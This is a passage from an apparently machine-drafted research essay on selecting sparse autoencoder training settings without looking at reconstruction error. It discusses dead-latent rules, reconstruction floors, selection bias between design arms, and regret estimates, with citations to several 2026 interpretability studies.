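*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* shows how to handle such a near miss. Its author fixed the SAE pairs, text positions, summary statistic and all the criteria before evaluating any of the methods being compared. Two ways of computing the same quantity then differed by 0.00011, just over the tolerance of 0.00010. The paper reports this as a failed check and adds that none of its results use either computation.

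The paper also uses dead latents to set the multiplier for the auxiliary loss during training. All eight runs share one multiplier, which depends on the total number of dead latents and the largest number in any one run. At the last checkpoint for one layer, the runs had seven dead latents in total and at most two each, so the multiplier was $7/(8 \times 2) = 0.4375$. A run with more dead latents gets the same multiplier as the others, which keeps the training recipe the same across the seeds that the paper compares.

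The published rule most similar in form concerns the strength of an intervention, not the training of an SAE. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares methods of changing a model's behaviour through an SAE. A stronger intervention would naturally have larger effects, so the study first matches the interventions on how much they change the model's predictions on average, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions stay the same.

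Its selector tries nine coefficients and picks the one whose average disturbance is closest to that of the reference method. If two are within $10^{-12}$ of the best match, it picks the one nearer to 1, or the smaller one if both are equally near. The selector does not use the linguistic effects that the study is meant to compare. Leaving out each of 17 blocks of calibration data in turn did not change the chosen coefficient, 1.25.

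Researchers choosing an SAE could adapt this check by leaving out blocks of held-out documents and reapplying the rule. If the choice changes, they should say so and report both settings. In the Pythia-6.9B example, a similar check across seeds would have revealed the near tie.

The same paper also reports that earlier results for its full set of examples were already known. Even if the selector has no access to outcomes, a researcher who knows them could choose a grid or a tie-break with those results in mind. A public record made before the runs is better protection. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a study of automatically discovered rewards for learning agents, published its code, candidate list, rule for choosing the winner and later tests in a timestamped repository before the search began, and recorded changes in dated amendments.

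A simpler approach is to use the same settings for every SAE design. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* does this for learning rate, optimiser and batch size, so differences in these options can't explain its results. This prevents one design from being tuned more than another, but the same settings don't always produce comparable SAEs.

*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by the Goodfire researcher chanind-goodfire, gives an extreme case. It compares learned-threshold SAEs whose optimisers store their internal values at different numerical precisions, with everything else the same, including the sparsity coefficient. The target L0 was 100, but the SAEs had an L0 of 17 at full precision, 70 with 8-bit storage, and 86 with 8-bit storage and a different rounding method. The difference didn't show in the training loss, and chanind-goodfire concluded that this design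 couldn't answer the question about reconstruction.

In an experiment with one seed, threshold updates were about 13 times smaller with 8-bit storage because rounding erased much of each change. Thresholds that can hardly move look settled, so a check of threshold drift alone might have passed these SAEs, but checking L0 would still have ruled them out.

### Can a useless autoencoder pass?

An SAE with useless directions can pass every step of the rule. For example, a TopK SAE with random directions and a learning rate of almost zero has an L0 of $k$ by construction, and nothing drifts because its weights barely change. If the activations are centred and vary equally in all directions, every latent has the same chance of being among the top $k$, so none is dead in a large enough sample. The rule would select this SAE over a well-trained one with 2% dead latents.

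For activations with 768 entries, 3,072 random latents and $k = 64$, such an SAE would have an FVU of about 0.75 if its encoder and decoder used the same directions. That reconstruction score would make it obvious that something was wrong, but under this rule you don't see the score until the choice is final.

The same problem occurs outside SAEs. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies tests for simplified descriptions of physical systems. One common test checks whether the simplified variables can predict their own future. A description that turns every state into zero passed this test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, because it always predicts zero correctly. The study then added a test of whether the description preserves measurements of the original system, and the all-zero description failed it on all 129.

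For SAEs, the corresponding addition is a reconstruction floor, meaning a maximum FVU for candidates. Applying it requires checking FVU, but a script can do this and return only "pass" or "fail" for each setting. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses such a floor to choose alternative SAEs for its experiments. The rule takes the SAE with the nearest L0, but only if its FVU is at most 0.5 and at most twice that of the primary SAE. On GPT-2, the rule excluded the alternative because its FVU of 0.729 exceeded both 0.5 and twice the primary's FVU of 0.278.

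A floor can also catch training failures that L0 misses. One of Delisle and Tan's three Gated runs on Qwen-2.5-7B failed, with an FVU of about 2.4 outside the dominant direction. Always predicting the mean would have given an FVU of 1. L0 ranged only from 47.7 to 57.6 across the three runs, so the failed run didn't stand out by L0.

The study has to set the floor before training. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* had no lower limit on performance in its rule for choosing training tasks, and the baseline methods barely learned anything on one of the tasks.

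A floor based on a simpler method would be less arbitrary than a round number. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with a version of PCA that keeps only the 64 largest coefficients for each token. Outside the dominant direction, PCA left 36% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2, compared with 14% for the SAE. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PCA left 47% unexplained and the SAE left 32%. Requiring an SAE to beat PCA with the same number of coefficients adapts the floor to each model without using any SAE's score. In the example with random directions, this version of PCA would have an FVU of about 0.61, so the random SAE would fail.

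An SAE can pass the floor without its directions being meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct perfectly with one active latent by having a latent for every possible direction, but such an SAE would have no interesting structure.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labelled strongly responding SAE latents by the next token most associated with their activity. It then removed each latent's contribution to test whether the model became worse at predicting that token. The SAEs recovered 93% to 99% of the variance, but only 45% of the labels passed this test, compared with 0.5% for control latents with similar activity.

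The rule also needs an upper limit on the dead fraction, because even the lowest dead fraction in a grid may be very high. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of image-generation models, trained TopK SAEs with five ways of preparing the input. At one layer, all five explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% to 7.4% of the dictionary. Without a limit, the rule would accept the one that used 7.4%. If the rule required 90% live latents, as in the weather-model study, no candidate would pass, and the researchers would know they needed a smaller dictionary or a different training recipe.

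### What the floor leaks

A reconstruction floor lets some information about the outcome into the selection. Suppose the FVUs of an arm's settings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the floor allows values up to $z$ standard deviations above the average. Keeping only the settings that pass changes their average FVU by

$$-s\,\frac{\phi(z)}{\Phi(z)}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $s = 0.005$ and a floor three standard deviations above the average, the change is only 0.00002. If the floor is at the average, it removes half the settings and lowers the average FVU by 0.004.

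A floor can therefore give one arm an unfair advantage. Suppose arm A's settings average 0.20 and arm B's average 0.30, both with a standard deviation of 0.005. A floor of 0.30 changes nothing in A but removes the worse half of B, which gives B an advantage of 0.004. Retraining on new seeds removes only the part of this advantage that came from luck. A loose floor, far from the scores of every sensible candidate, avoids the problem.

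*Beyond the Hard Budget* uses a much tighter floor, the baseline's own reconstruction error. In the invented example, a floor of 0.145 would have left only setting 3 after the L0 and drift checks. FVU would then have determined the choice, even though the researchers could still say that they ranked settings only by dead fraction.

### How blind is the rule?

Even without a floor, the rule is only partly blind to reconstruction quality, because all three diagnostics are related to it. Matching L0 removes the strongest link, but dead latents can still affect FVU. In the invented grid, the rank correlation between the dead fraction and FVU is 0.6. The link can also be very weak. In the D-Scope example, the share of the dictionary in use varied fivefold while explained variance stayed the same to four decimal places.

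If fewer dead latents usually mean lower FVU, the rule is more likely to pick a reasonably good setting in each arm. But this relationship biases the comparison between arms if it is stronger in one arm or if one arm has more candidates. The arms therefore need the same number of candidates, even when nobody looks at FVU.

The candidate settings can also reflect earlier tuning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed several JumpReLU options because the new values performed better on their synthetic data. A study that builds its grid around published values benefits from such tuning, and a well-known method has usually been tuned more than a new one. Blind selection within the grid can't correct this difference.

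### Designs that reach L0 by construction

The rule may favour TopK because its L0 is fixed in advance. All six settings in a TopK grid will usually pass step 3, while four of six in a JumpReLU grid might fail. That would leave six TopK candidates from which to choose a low dead fraction, but only two JumpReLU candidates.

In the transcoder comparison by Zhuo and colleagues, the rule would have rejected the entire JumpReLU arm because its L0 was far above the target. Its dead fraction was also far above the 3.0% to 3.2% of the three TopK-based designs. BatchTopK would also have missed the L0 target once it used fixed thresholds, leaving only the two designs that select exactly 360 latents for every token.

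Rejecting these arms shows only that the researchers haven't yet produced comparable SAEs, not that the other designs are better. To produce them, researchers can adjust the penalty during training, as the controller in *SynthSAEBench* does for JumpReLU and L1 SAEs. For BatchTopK, they can recalculate the thresholds after training. They can also require the same number of surviving candidates in every arm, rather than the same number of runs. Designs that are difficult to train will then need more runs, which the paper should report as part of the compute the method requires.

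TopK also passes step 4 more easily, because it has no thresholds to track and its L0 hardly changes. For TopK, the three-part rule selects mostly by dead fraction, and a low learning rate helps a setting pass because it tends to leave fewer latents dead. A check on whether the latents' directions are still changing, made before the learning rate starts to fall, would apply to every design.

### When the rule tunes one arm badly

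Every choice made without FVU risks leaving an arm with poor reconstruction. Let $R_A$ be the regret in arm A, meaning the difference between the true FVU of the chosen setting and that of the best setting in the grid, and let $R_B$ be the same for arm B. With the definitions used earlier for best-tuned and blind-tuned comparisons,

$$\Delta_{\text{blind}} = \Delta_{\text{best}} + R_A - R_B$$

The rule doesn't affect the comparison if it worsens reconstruction equally in both arms. But if it worsens reconstruction by 0.005 in arm A and only 0.001 in arm B, the comparison shifts by 0.004 against A.

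Regret depends partly on how well the diagnostics rank the settings. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) examines this in a different area, detecting inputs on which a model is over- or underconfident. In simulations where the true score was available, the study chose settings by a substitute score, and regret was lower when the two scores ranked the settings more similarly. The rankings agreed less when all settings had nearly the same true score, but the study attributes this to the settings being hard to tell apart rather than to a misleading substitute.

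For SAEs, researchers can estimate regret by publishing the FVU of every setting in the grid after the choice is final. In the invented example, the four settings with the right L0 have FVUs from 0.141 to 0.149, and the chosen one has 0.146, so its regret within this group is about 0.005. If each setting has only one run, this estimate is slightly too high on average, because the lowest FVU is partly luck. If the estimated regrets differ between arms by as much as the study's result, researchers should retrain the settings with the lowest FVU on new seeds and report both comparisons.

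Publishing the grid also lets readers account for how much tuning each method received. For a small Pythia model, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* lists 72 combinations of five settings for its proposed method and six values of $k$ for TopK, so TopK had only one candidate at any one L0.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* shows what a paper can omit without such a list. Its submitted version didn't mention that the authors had tuned the initial thresholds separately for each configuration, or that only one of the reported configurations reset thresholds when it revived dead latents. The current version discloses both. It also keeps earlier trial runs, which don't count towards the published results, in the released files so readers can check what the authors tried before choosing the final configurations.
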